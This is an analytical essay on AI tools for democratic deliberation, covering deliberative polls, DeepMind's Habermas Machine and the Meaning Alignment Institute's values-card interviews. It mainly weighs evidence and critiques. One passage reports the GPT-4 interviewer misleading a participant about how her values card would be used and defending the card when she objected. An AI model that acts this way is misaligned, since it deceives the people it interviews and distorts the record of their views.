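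These features occurred together, so comparing Dallas with Colorado cannot show how much each one contributes. Mixed groups are probably the most important, since a group that already agrees has nobody to argue the other side with conviction. In earlier deliberative polls that separated reading from discussion, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Whatever the exact cause, growing agreement within one group is weak evidence of agreement in the country, and an observer who visited only Boulder could have mistaken polarisation for consensus.

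### Do the organisers steer the result?

Even if the groups were mixed, the organisers could have influenced the results. They choose the proposals, the arguments in the briefing and the experts, and a moderator can influence a group with just a facial expression. In Dallas, Republicans moved towards the position more favourable to immigrants or refugees on all five polarised immigration proposals, as one would expect if the material leaned that way.

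Fishkin and his colleagues reply that experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the material, and that they train moderators not to reveal their opinions. Over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, and the share was also over 90% within each group of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Opinion also moved in both political directions, left on immigration and right on the economy, where Democrats abandoned some of their own party's most ambitious proposals.

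This is a good answer to the claim of a general liberal bias. It is less convincing on any single issue, because a briefing could lean left on immigration and right on taxes. Participants may notice a pushy moderator, but they are less likely to notice that the briefing left out a strong argument. Opinions on immigration may instead have moved because many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. Telling these explanations apart would take a second briefing, written by another team that both parties trust. Until someone tries that, deliberative polls are a useful comparison for language models, which is how DeliberationBench uses them, but they are not a neutral record of what the public thinks.

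### Why use AI at all?

Fishkin has described a trilemma in democratic reform. Attempts to secure any two of mass participation, political equality (everyone's views count equally) and deliberation tend to undermine the third. A random sample of 500 people can deliberate as equals, but this leaves out almost everyone. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote, but most have little incentive to study the question because one vote is so unlikely to affect the result. Open public meetings could involve many people in serious discussion, but those with spare time and confidence would dominate.

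Cost is a large part of the problem. Enríquez and colleagues note that deliberative polls need trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments to participants, which usually limits them to a few hundred people. They describe the result as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They argue that language models could help people reflect on their views, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, at a small extra cost per person.

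Stanford's online platform already uses an automated moderator for small video discussions, and one event had up to 1,000 participants in 104 groups. Automated moderation makes deliberation cheaper, but it does not by itself give everyone the time to take part or persuade people who dislike politics to join. Equality is also harder to protect if the model interprets some participants more accurately than others, or if its summaries leave out minority views.

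An automated moderator can leave the rest of a deliberative poll unchanged, including the private questionnaires. But a system like the Habermas Machine writes a statement for the group to endorse, so the model's wording becomes part of the result.

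## How does the Habermas Machine reach agreement, and what did its experiments show?

The Habermas Machine mediates between people who never speak to one another. Each member of a small group writes an opinion in private, and the system returns a text meant to express what the group shares. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report the main experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as they read him, held that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

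### From private opinions to a group statement

A session lasts about an hour and covers three questions on British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It runs as follows:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a position on each question, for example that taxes are too high.
2. For the first question, each participant has five minutes to write a paragraph giving an opinion. The average length is 65 words, and most people include their reasons.
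3. A language model takes in all the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate group statements.
4. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the 16. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 to produce several winners.
5. Participants see these statements, rate how strongly they endorse each one, and rank them. The same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
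6. Each participant writes a private critique of the favourite, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. Participants rate and rank the revisions, then choose between the best original and the best revision.
8. After all three questions, participants rate the positions from step 1 again.

Steps 5 and 7 measure endorsement, while convergence can show up only in the difference between steps 1 and 8.

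Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the first on group statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. They trained the reward model, which is 50 times smaller, on earlier participants' rankings. It gives every statement a score for each person, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that the person prefers the higher one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of one means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%. The model bases these predictions on what the person has written about the question, so two participants who submitted the same paragraph would get the same predicted ranking, however different their politics.

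### What the simulated election rewards

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If the results form a cycle, as they did with coal, gas and wind, the method uses chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. It also works well with near-duplicates, which matters when one model has written all 16 statements. In a simple count of first choices, ten slight variations on a popular statement would split its support and could let a less popular one win.

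Suppose five people discuss the voting age, and the system has three candidate statements. "For" supports lowering it to 16, "Against" supports keeping it at 18, and "Mild" says that young people's views matter and that any change needs care.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | For | Mild | Against |
| Two people | Against | Mild | For |
| One person | Mild | For | Against |

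Mild beats both For and Against by three to two. The two opponents of the change prefer it to For, the two supporters prefer it to Against, and the fifth person ranks it first. So Mild wins the election, although four of the five people preferred something else and it would have come last in a count of first choices.

A reader of the winning text could not tell that the group was evenly split between two opposite answers, that only one person had ranked the text first, or whether the group liked it. The separate endorsement ratings matter because rankings record only an order. The four would have ranked Mild second whether they thought it excellent or merely less bad than the opposing statement.

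Choosing the option that wins every two-way contest is a reasonable rule. The town chose gas by the same rule, and that settled what kind of power station to build. But a group that chooses Mild still hasn't answered whether 16-year-olds should vote.

### An earlier version tried several ideas of fairness

The system grew out of work by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which involved 3,211 people in 746 groups. That version also wrote 16 candidates and predicted each person's reaction. Instead of holding an election, it fed the predicted levels of agreement into a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

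W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n members, and α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality between them. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the lowest score counts. They call this limit Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst off.

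If one statement has predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and another has five scores of 5, the first wins under the utilitarian rule because its average is higher, at 6 to 5. The second wins under the Rawlsian rule because its lowest score is higher, at 5 to 2. The second also wins at α = 2, which is between the two rules, by 5 to about 4.7.

In the experiment, the choice of function made no reliable difference to the average agreement or the agreement of the most dissenting member. One possible reason is that the 16 candidates were too alike for the functions to pick very different texts. Bakker and colleagues also point out that the utilitarian function had already raised the lowest ratings along with the average.

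The later switch to rankings had a different motive. A welfare function assumes that one person's "6" means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Looking back on the 2024 study in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the voting rule as a "transparent lever" that designers could adjust to give minorities more influence. The 2022 result is a reason to test whether changing the rule has any effect.

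### Do people endorse the statements?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a generous bonus whenever the group preferred theirs, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

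This is a modest lead over well-motivated amateurs, and a professional mediator might have matched the machine. Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, and participants favoured longer texts, but its advantage in endorsement remained after an adjustment for length. Neither the machine nor the amateurs could use critiques to revise their statements in this experiment.

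Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. According to the summary of the 2024 paper, the machine was also seen as fairer. But the ratings from these 155 people showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

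The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, recruited in three batches. Participants chose the best revision over the best original statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. A further experiment with 245 people tested whether participants might prefer revisions only because they had put effort into criticising the original. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked some statements that used the critiques and some that ignored them. They ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so they did think the critiques improved the text.

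Ablation tests what each part of a system contributes by removing one part at a time. According to Tessler and colleagues in the 2026 paper, ablations showed that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. In the 2022 version, fine-tuning had improved agreement ratings over three times as much as the selection step did. If the later result is right, much of the endorsement comes from choosing, out of many wordings, the one that people are most likely to approve. That could mean the system is good at finding what a group shares, or at finding phrases nobody objects to.

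The best evidence against the second explanation comes from the 2022 experiments, in which Bakker and colleagues sometimes generated a statement from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone. The people left out agreed with the statement 0.47 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale, although they rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore depend on what particular people write, and are not just pleasant prose that would suit any group. But half a point is a fairly small difference, given that these people's opinions were not used at all. Bakker and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly why people prefer the statements, which may also be better written or more sensible in general.

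The 2022 system often produced a statement that everyone in a discussion could support. In about half the discussions, members began on opposite sides of the question, and in 40.8% of those, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements. This figure measures whether members endorsed a statement, not whether their own views moved closer together.

### Do participants' own views converge?

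Tessler and colleagues measured convergence with an index of group agreement, which is the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The index doesn't measure how strongly people hold their views.

After the sessions, agreement had risen by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three batches. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so a rise of about eight points equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first batch, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

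In a comparison experiment, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. The rise in agreement therefore did not come simply from reading what other people think. Nor did it come from people answering at random, as many of Converse's respondents seemed to do, because random answers would have affected both experiments.

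However, the comparison does not isolate what caused the convergence. Participants in the main experiments read statements that were presented as the group's view and that the system had selected for their appeal, and they could then criticise them. Participants who only read opinions did none of this. The critiques were probably not essential, because the experiment with human mediators had none, and views still converged to a similar extent in the rounds the human mediator won. That analysis was exploratory and used only the humans' more successful statements, but it suggests that a good group statement can bring people closer together whoever writes it.

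Participants can endorse a group statement without changing their view. In 30.1% of cases they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60.3% they reported no change. Yet in 66.6% of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original written opinion did. So in at least a quarter of cases, a participant preferred the group's text to their own while also reporting that their view had not changed. The machine may have put their view into better words, or the text may have been general enough to fit the view they already had.

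People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved more towards the others in their group. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, since someone already moving towards the group's view will tend to like a text that expresses it.

The second measurement came at the end of the same session, so these results don't show whether the new agreement lasted. In Dallas, where participants spent a weekend together, most of the convergence on policy had disappeared ten months later. Until someone asks the machine's participants again after a similar interval, we can't know how much of their agreement was formed.

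### Critiques gave the minority more weight in the text

A mediator seeking the highest approval could write for the majority and ignore everyone else. To see whether the machine did this, Tessler and colleagues used another language model to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then placed every text on a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" to the question, and calculated how much weight each side's opinions must have had to put the group statement where it was. If four people are at 1 and one is at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the dissenter a weight of 0.29.

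Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority and so prompts critiques from the minority, and that these critiques move the revised statement towards the minority's views.

Although the statements gave more room to dissenters, the participants tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that had seen more statements leaning towards the majority did not shift towards it more than other groups, which suggests that simply repeating the majority view did not cause the shift.

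The measure is rough. The positions it assigned to people's paragraphs correlated at 0.64 with the ratings the same people gave, so it misses much of what they thought. It also reduces each text to a point between yes and no, so a statement could sit at the right point and still leave out the reason that mattered most to the minority.

### A representative sample of 200

Most of the study's 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment site. Only 200 were a representative sample of UK residents, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 that way. The Sortition Foundation, which helps to run citizens' assemblies, recruited the 200 to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert witnesses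 or fact-finding.

Endorsement was about as high as in the main experiments, and agreement within groups again increased. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
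| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two rows than for the others. Opinion on Brexit did not change at all, and most people had presumably made up their minds about it long before.

Asylum and national pride went from minority to majority support, so a report of public opinion based on these results would have reached different conclusions before and after. The two changes also run in opposite political directions, which makes a simple left-wing or right-wing bias in the model less likely. To look for bias, Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards "yes" also shifted more towards "yes", and found no significant relationship. But this test relies on differences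 between groups, so it could not have detected a bias that tilted the statements by the same amount in every group.

### Invented compromises and bland ones

The machine sometimes finds common ground by proposing something new. In an example from the study's supplementary materials, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, an idea no participant had suggested. In the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people who fail to vote, while the fifth still disagreed.

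Good human mediators do this too, and a group may be grateful for an idea it had missed. The result could be formed agreement if the members weighed the proposal and kept to it, but it isn't found agreement, since nobody held the view beforehand. Another run of the system might have proposed moving elections to a weekend, and the group might have liked that just as much. Repeating the process with the same opinions would show how much the compromise depends on chance. The proposal also changes the subject slightly, because people on both sides can support higher turnout without settling whether the state may compel anyone to vote.

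In a less flattering, randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues, three people considered whether to lower speed limits. One thought the limits were mostly fine, one wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and one said yes, because slower driving would reduce pollution, save fuel and prevent deaths. The machine wrote that "we" believe the current limits are appropriate, then recommended stricter enforcement and better education about the effects of fast driving, including on fuel and pollution. It thus used the third person's reasons to support a policy that person had rejected.

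Larger groups could have the opposite problem. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that simply expanding the procedure and aiming for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". If one person in ten objects to a claim, a random group of five will contain no objector 59% of the time, but a group of 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The Schulze method does not require unanimity, so a specific statement can still win, but there is more reason to leave the claim out when the statement has to satisfy more people.

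They suggest dividing large groups into smaller ones. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to spot. The final text might not be any more specific, though, since it would have been through three rounds of compromise. The experiments used groups of about five, so there is no evidence yet for either the warning or the remedy.

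### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics object to the machine's purpose more than to its performance. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about the kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the argument that Habermas did not want organisers to steer deliberation towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, expands on this point. For Habermas, people must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their views, but a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed. In 2022 he called consensus "unattainable".

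The Habermas Machine always returns a group statement. Palomo Hernández objects that its design does not let a group conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable.

Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground need not mean consensus. They use the term for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement could therefore say that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, and people could endorse it as a fair account of their views. This aim is sensible, and a text that identifies the real disagreement might be more useful than Mild. But the voting rule doesn't favour such a text, which wins only if the reward model predicts that people will rank it above a smoother one. Their answer also makes high endorsement a weaker result than it sounds, because people can accept a text for the sake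 of conversation without sharing its values.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants did not choose what to discuss. The researchers wrote 175 sample questions, Chinchilla produced 10,000 more in the same style, and the researchers then removed some, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. This limits what we can learn from the experiments about the most bitter disputes. Palomo Hernández acknowledges, though, that a group using the machine could bring its own question.

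### Participants never meet

In each discussion, participants write twice and evaluate the machine's statements twice, always alone. Palomo Hernández does not consider this deliberation, because nobody has to defend an argument to anyone else. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra agrees in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, and adds that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust, respect or understand their opponents. Without those measurements, he argues, it is hard to know whether the machine helps people engage with one another or "merely creates the illusion of consensus".

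Private mediation lets people say what they think without worrying about how others will react, and it prevents a confident speaker from dominating. In surveys after the discussions, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Many also said they had learned about other viewpoints, which partly answers Sætra. But Tessler and colleagues concede that it may be hard to build trust and empathy through an anonymous procedure. The participants in Dallas left feeling warmer towards the other party, and there is no comparable figure for the machine.

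None of the seven evaluation experiments compared the machine with a live discussion. The people who read one another's opinions did not converge, but they could not ask questions or reply. That result shows that the machine does more to bring opinions together than an exchange of short essays, but not whether it does more than an hour of conversation with a competent moderator.

Sætra also suggests that people may judge a text less critically when they think a neutral machine wrote it. Participants knew that an algorithm was writing the group statements, so this could have raised endorsement. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same text and naming a different author to each. Not everyone trusts machines, however. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* contrasts the positive results with a less favourable survey of 1,850 Germans about using AI in deliberation, although those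 respondents were judging the idea and had not seen any AI output.

### Does the system reward agreeable wording?

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that language models create "illusions of consensus" by producing generic statements that most people can accept. Connor mainly criticizes Polis, a platform where people vote on short comments, and an experiment in which its developers asked a language model to write comments likely to win broad support. The objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, because its participants give reasons as well as positions, and they read and correct the result. Connor notes that the Polis experiment replaced this human check with more model output. The experiment with 245 people showed that participants' critiques do make a difference.

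Still, the system has the basic incentive Connor describes. The reward model learns from people's rankings, so it favors whatever makes them rank a text highly, whether that is accuracy, good prose or vagueness. Critiques help only if somebody notices what is missing and cares enough to write about it. In the voting age example, the four people who wanted a clear answer might each complain that Mild is evasive, but they would ask for opposite changes, and the safest revision might be another version of Mild.

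Zaghouani proposes changing the incentive so that a statement earns points for endorsement, for covering the main clusters of opinion and for representing minority views, and loses points for leaving out important criticisms. Every statement would have to include a line naming the remaining conflicts. Mild would score badly for coverage, and its extra line would have to name the group's split over whether to lower the voting age. Nobody has yet tried this design on real groups, and someone would have to decide how many points each goal is worth.

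### No independent team has repeated the experiments

Tessler and colleagues registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, found similar results in three batches of participants, and published the questions and the participants' ratings. But Palomo Hernández observed in 2025 that only the machine's designers had tested it, and no outside replication seems to have appeared since. *Habermolt* (2026) builds on the idea without repeating the study. It argues that the machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it uses AI representatives to do that work. A representative's approval of a statement is a prediction that the person would endorse it, and the person has had no chance to change their own view.

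## Does an AI interviewer find shared values beneath political disagreement?

The Habermas Machine works with the opinions people write down, while Moral Graph Elicitation, the method behind the abortion interviews, is meant to uncover the values behind such opinions. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a person who repeats a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" often holds an underlying value that their political opponents could respect, and that the right questions can bring it out. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to ask those questions.

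### From an opinion to a card

Participants first choose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. One is the Christian girl's question about abortion. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and the interviewing chatbot then tries to find out why.

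The chatbot can ask what the participant pays attention to in similar choices, or what a rule is meant to protect. If that fails, it can ask for a story about the participant's own life or someone they admire. Klingefjord and colleagues focus on attention because two people who both value honesty may look for different things. One might watch for claims that go beyond the evidence, while the other notices whether their words feel true to who they are.

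The interview produces a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", from the homework question, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

A card can differ greatly from what the participant first wrote, as one published transcript shows. The participant first wrote that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and she would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked the participant about her own life, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to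 their religious beliefs.

She objected that this should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute was collecting the cards to fine-tune one model for everybody. She objected again, then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians".

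The card reflects her statement to the chatbot that she turns to the Bible for guidance. But it omits killing, which was her reason for opposing the abortion. A Christian who supports abortion rights could endorse the same card, and their agreement would depend on that omission.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* says its interviewer checks that it is not planting values in people's minds, or "finding a value that just sounds good". In this transcript, however, the chatbot responded to an objection by defending the card instead of rewriting it. Interviewers can also change the values they are trying to record, since even short conversations with a chatbot can have lasting effects on people's moral values (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*).

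### From cards to a ranking

Before participants see their card, the system looks for an existing card that means the same thing and, if it finds one, shows them that card instead. Without some merging, nobody could say that two people share a value, and 95% of participants later said their merged card represented them well. But merging is another step at which differences can disappear.

Participants then look at other people's cards and pick the ones that would be wise to apply to their question. Finally, they read three of GPT-4's stories about a change of values and say whether the person in each became wiser. A person counts as wiser only if the new value makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with other concerns. If enough participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. Each arrow applies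 to a context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

The researchers rank the cards with PageRank, the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a card that itself ranks highly. Suppose a graph has just three cards, loosely based on real ones from the trial:

- List: give the user a range of viewpoints.
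- Explore: help the user explore the options, perhaps with a mentor.
- Critique: help the user think critically about each viewpoint.

Readers have agreed that Explore is wiser than List and that Critique is wiser than Explore. A card's score is the share of time that someone wandering around this graph would spend on it in the long run. At each step, they follow an arrow 85% of the time, the usual setting for PageRank, and jump to a random card 15% of the time. No arrow leads away from Critique, so from there they always jump.

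List receives only random jumps, which give it a score of x. Explore receives the same number of random jumps plus 85% of the traffic from List, so its score is 1.85x. Critique receives the same number of random jumps plus 85% of the traffic from Explore, so its score is about 2.57x. The scores must add up to 1, so List gets 0.18, Explore 0.34 and Critique 0.47.

Critique wins, although nobody compared it with List. It would also win if six people in ten had written List in their interviews and only one in ten had written Critique. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this, and compare it to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people in turn. They argue that a vote or an average would instead select "the fat middle of wisdom". The weakness is that someone who prefers Explore to List has not necessarily accepted Critique. The coal, gas and wind example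 showed that majority preferences can even be circular.

In 60 of the trial's interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of those interviews. As more people's judgements came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank list but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the method identifies expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. But their definition of expertise leaves out women who had an unplanned pregnancy and never considered an abortion because they believe it is wrong, and their experience may be just as relevant.

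### What the trial found

The trial took each of its 500 participants about 15 minutes, and 97% of them reached a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. They rated the experience more highly than a comparison group rated Collective Constitutional AI, a method in which people vote on short comments.

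Another much-cited figure, 89%, is harder to interpret because it has been described in three different ways. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value alongside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% said yes. In an appendix, they describe the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper by the same team and many others, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) say that 89% considered both the process and the output fair.

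These are different results, since a voter can think an election was fair and still wish the other candidate had won. The first description gives the most detail about what participants saw, so it is safest to treat the 89% as acceptance of a ranking, not proof that people came to prefer the winner.

The evidence for agreement between the parties is weaker than it sounds. The Institute acknowledges that Republicans and Democrats produced slightly different values, and that people would "seem to disagree" if they had voted for one value or another. It looked instead for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged the same third value wiser than the one they had chosen.

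Each case needs only two people, who will have read different stories about the third value. Suppose 70% of people in both parties approve whatever story they read. A Republican and a Democrat who read stories leading to the same card would then both approve 49% of the time, and a trial of this size could easily produce many such pairs. The share of each party that approved each arrow would be more informative. The Institute has published its data, so other researchers could work on this.

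### Four ways to remove conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues say they could build a coherent graph on contentious topics because their process "avoids value conflicts in multiple ways". They give a sensible reason for each, but finding little conflict is weaker evidence of shared values the more conflict the method has already removed.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* does not count slogans as values. People may adopt a slogan because of peer pressure, or because it expresses a deeper concern that the other side shares. The examples even include "white supremacy", where the interviewer might find an underlying wish to protect one's community. The person does have to agree that the new wording captures what they care about. But agreeing that communities should be protected does not settle the dispute over who belongs to them and what may be done to everyone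 else.

"Abortion is murder" may also be a considered belief about the moral status of a foetus. The researchers had a language model rate how ideological people's first answers were. One criterion was whether an answer made strong moral judgements about other people's lives, as most arguments against slavery would. The ratings did not correlate with how well people later felt their card expressed what they cared about. The interviewer may find something real behind even the most partisan answers, or people may tend to approve their card whatever they said first.

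Tying values to contexts removes other conflicts. People in different circumstances often need different values, and averaging their answers would lose this information. One value might be best when a user is in distress, and another when the user has a decision to make. But the girl in the abortion question may well be in distress, and she certainly has a decision to make. If opposing values are judged best in the two contexts, someone still has to decide which one the reply should follow. GPT-4 also writes the descriptions of the contexts, although participants see them when they judge the stories.

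If two values still conflict, the next step is to look for a third that balances them. Edelman and colleagues give the example of honesty and tact, which might be reconciled by using respect for the other person to decide when each should come first. People learn to do this as they grow up, and there is no reason why a group could not do it too. But a proposed balance can favour one side. In the religious part of the abortion graph, the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Someone who thinks that scripture settles the matter may see leaving it to her conscience as the opposing view in religious language.

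The authors leave any remaining conflict out of the graph. They prefer this to imposing an answer, and say the model can use its own discretion in such cases. They report leaving conflicts out about 4% of the time. Though few, the omitted comparisons could be the ones people care about most, and leaving them to the model gives its own tendencies more influence. The Institute's earlier count of two omissions out of 71 also covers only disputes about which value was wiser. A separate rule dropped comparisons when the answers were too scattered between "wiser", "less wise", "unrelated" and "unsure".

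The Institute acknowledges that the process should not decide questions where one group must win and another must lose, and says that several steps are meant to filter them out. Abortion law looks like such a question, so the trial can't show whether shared values would settle it.

### The stories argue for one side

The arrows depend on GPT-4's stories. For each pair of values, the model first writes down what both were "really about", then what the person learned and how their attention changed. It then turns these notes into a short first-person story.

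The published example moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success and stuck to routines, but felt exhausted and uninspired. After a conversation with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily spent hours researching it without having to force it, and concluded that curiosity can lead to growth that is more enjoyable and lasting.

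The opposite story is easy to write. Suppose the narrator used to follow whatever seemed exciting, took up astronomy, the guitar and Spanish, and gave each up when it got difficult. Then a strict teacher insisted on half an hour of practice a day. A year later the narrator could play well enough to enjoy it, and realised that discipline had made the interest last. Many readers would probably say this person had become wiser too.

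Klingefjord and colleagues wrote their instructions so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They wanted readers to judge whether one value improved on another, not which one they liked, and found that a story made this easier. They also compare the stories to the learning that happens in deliberation. But participants in a deliberative poll hear arguments for and against each proposal, while readers of these stories hear only from someone who has made the change and is glad about it. The astronomy story also barely addresses homework that bores a 10-year-old and still has to be done.

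The trial reports no control in which participants read stories favoring the reverse change. Researchers could write two equally persuasive stories for each pair of values and randomly assign participants to read one. If 80% approved the move from discipline to curiosity and only 20% approved the move back, the participants would be showing a real preference for curiosity. If instead 75% approved the move back, most of the agreement would come from the storytelling. Without this comparison, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

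This could change the winners. In the three-card example, if readers had instead seen and approved a story that went from Critique to Explore, Explore would have scored 0.57 and the other two cards 0.21 each.

Klingefjord and colleagues might point out that the real graph was coherent, with only one small loop. Careless judgments of the stories might have produced many loops like the one in the votes on coal, gas and wind. But a language model selected the pairs and wrote the stories, and it may have had fairly consistent opinions about which values are better. If most readers approved most stories, the model's consistency would keep loops rare, whatever the readers thought.

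The authors concede the risk of model bias and suggest using real accounts of how participants changed their minds. This would be an improvement, because the experiences would at least be people's own, but the accounts would still need to include changes of mind in both directions.

### Do the cards fit everything?

The trial also tested whether values could carry over from one situation to another. When participants selected wise cards for their question, some of the cards they could choose from came from interviews about the other two questions. They chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for another question 38.3% of the time.

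Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. This may be right, since helping someone think critically is useful to both a worried parent and a girl considering an abortion. It would also be convenient for AI developers, who cannot interview the public about every situation a model will face.

But the same numbers could mean that the cards are too agreeable to distinguish between situations. The authors argue elsewhere that values are "highly contextual" and that their cards are more specific than ordinary principles. If so, we might expect a card about abortion to do better on the abortion question than a card about weapons. People passed over more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they evidently liked some more than others, but on average it made no difference whether a card was about the subject at hand.

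The way the system chose the cards makes both readings less certain. It gathered the 12 most popular and the 12 newest cards, then showed each participant the six closest in meaning to their own. A card from another question was therefore likely to appear only if it resembled something the participant had said. A fairer test would draw cards at random from all three questions, and could include some plainly unsuitable ones to see whether people reject them.

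A similar control would help with the 89.1% who felt well represented. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, ran a small study with one. Twenty people chatted casually with a bot for about a month. A language model then answered questions on their behalf, and they rated the answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing how the model had produced them. These were the average ratings on two questions about society and on questions that participants had written themselves:

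| Basis of the answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's answers to a values questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the person's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

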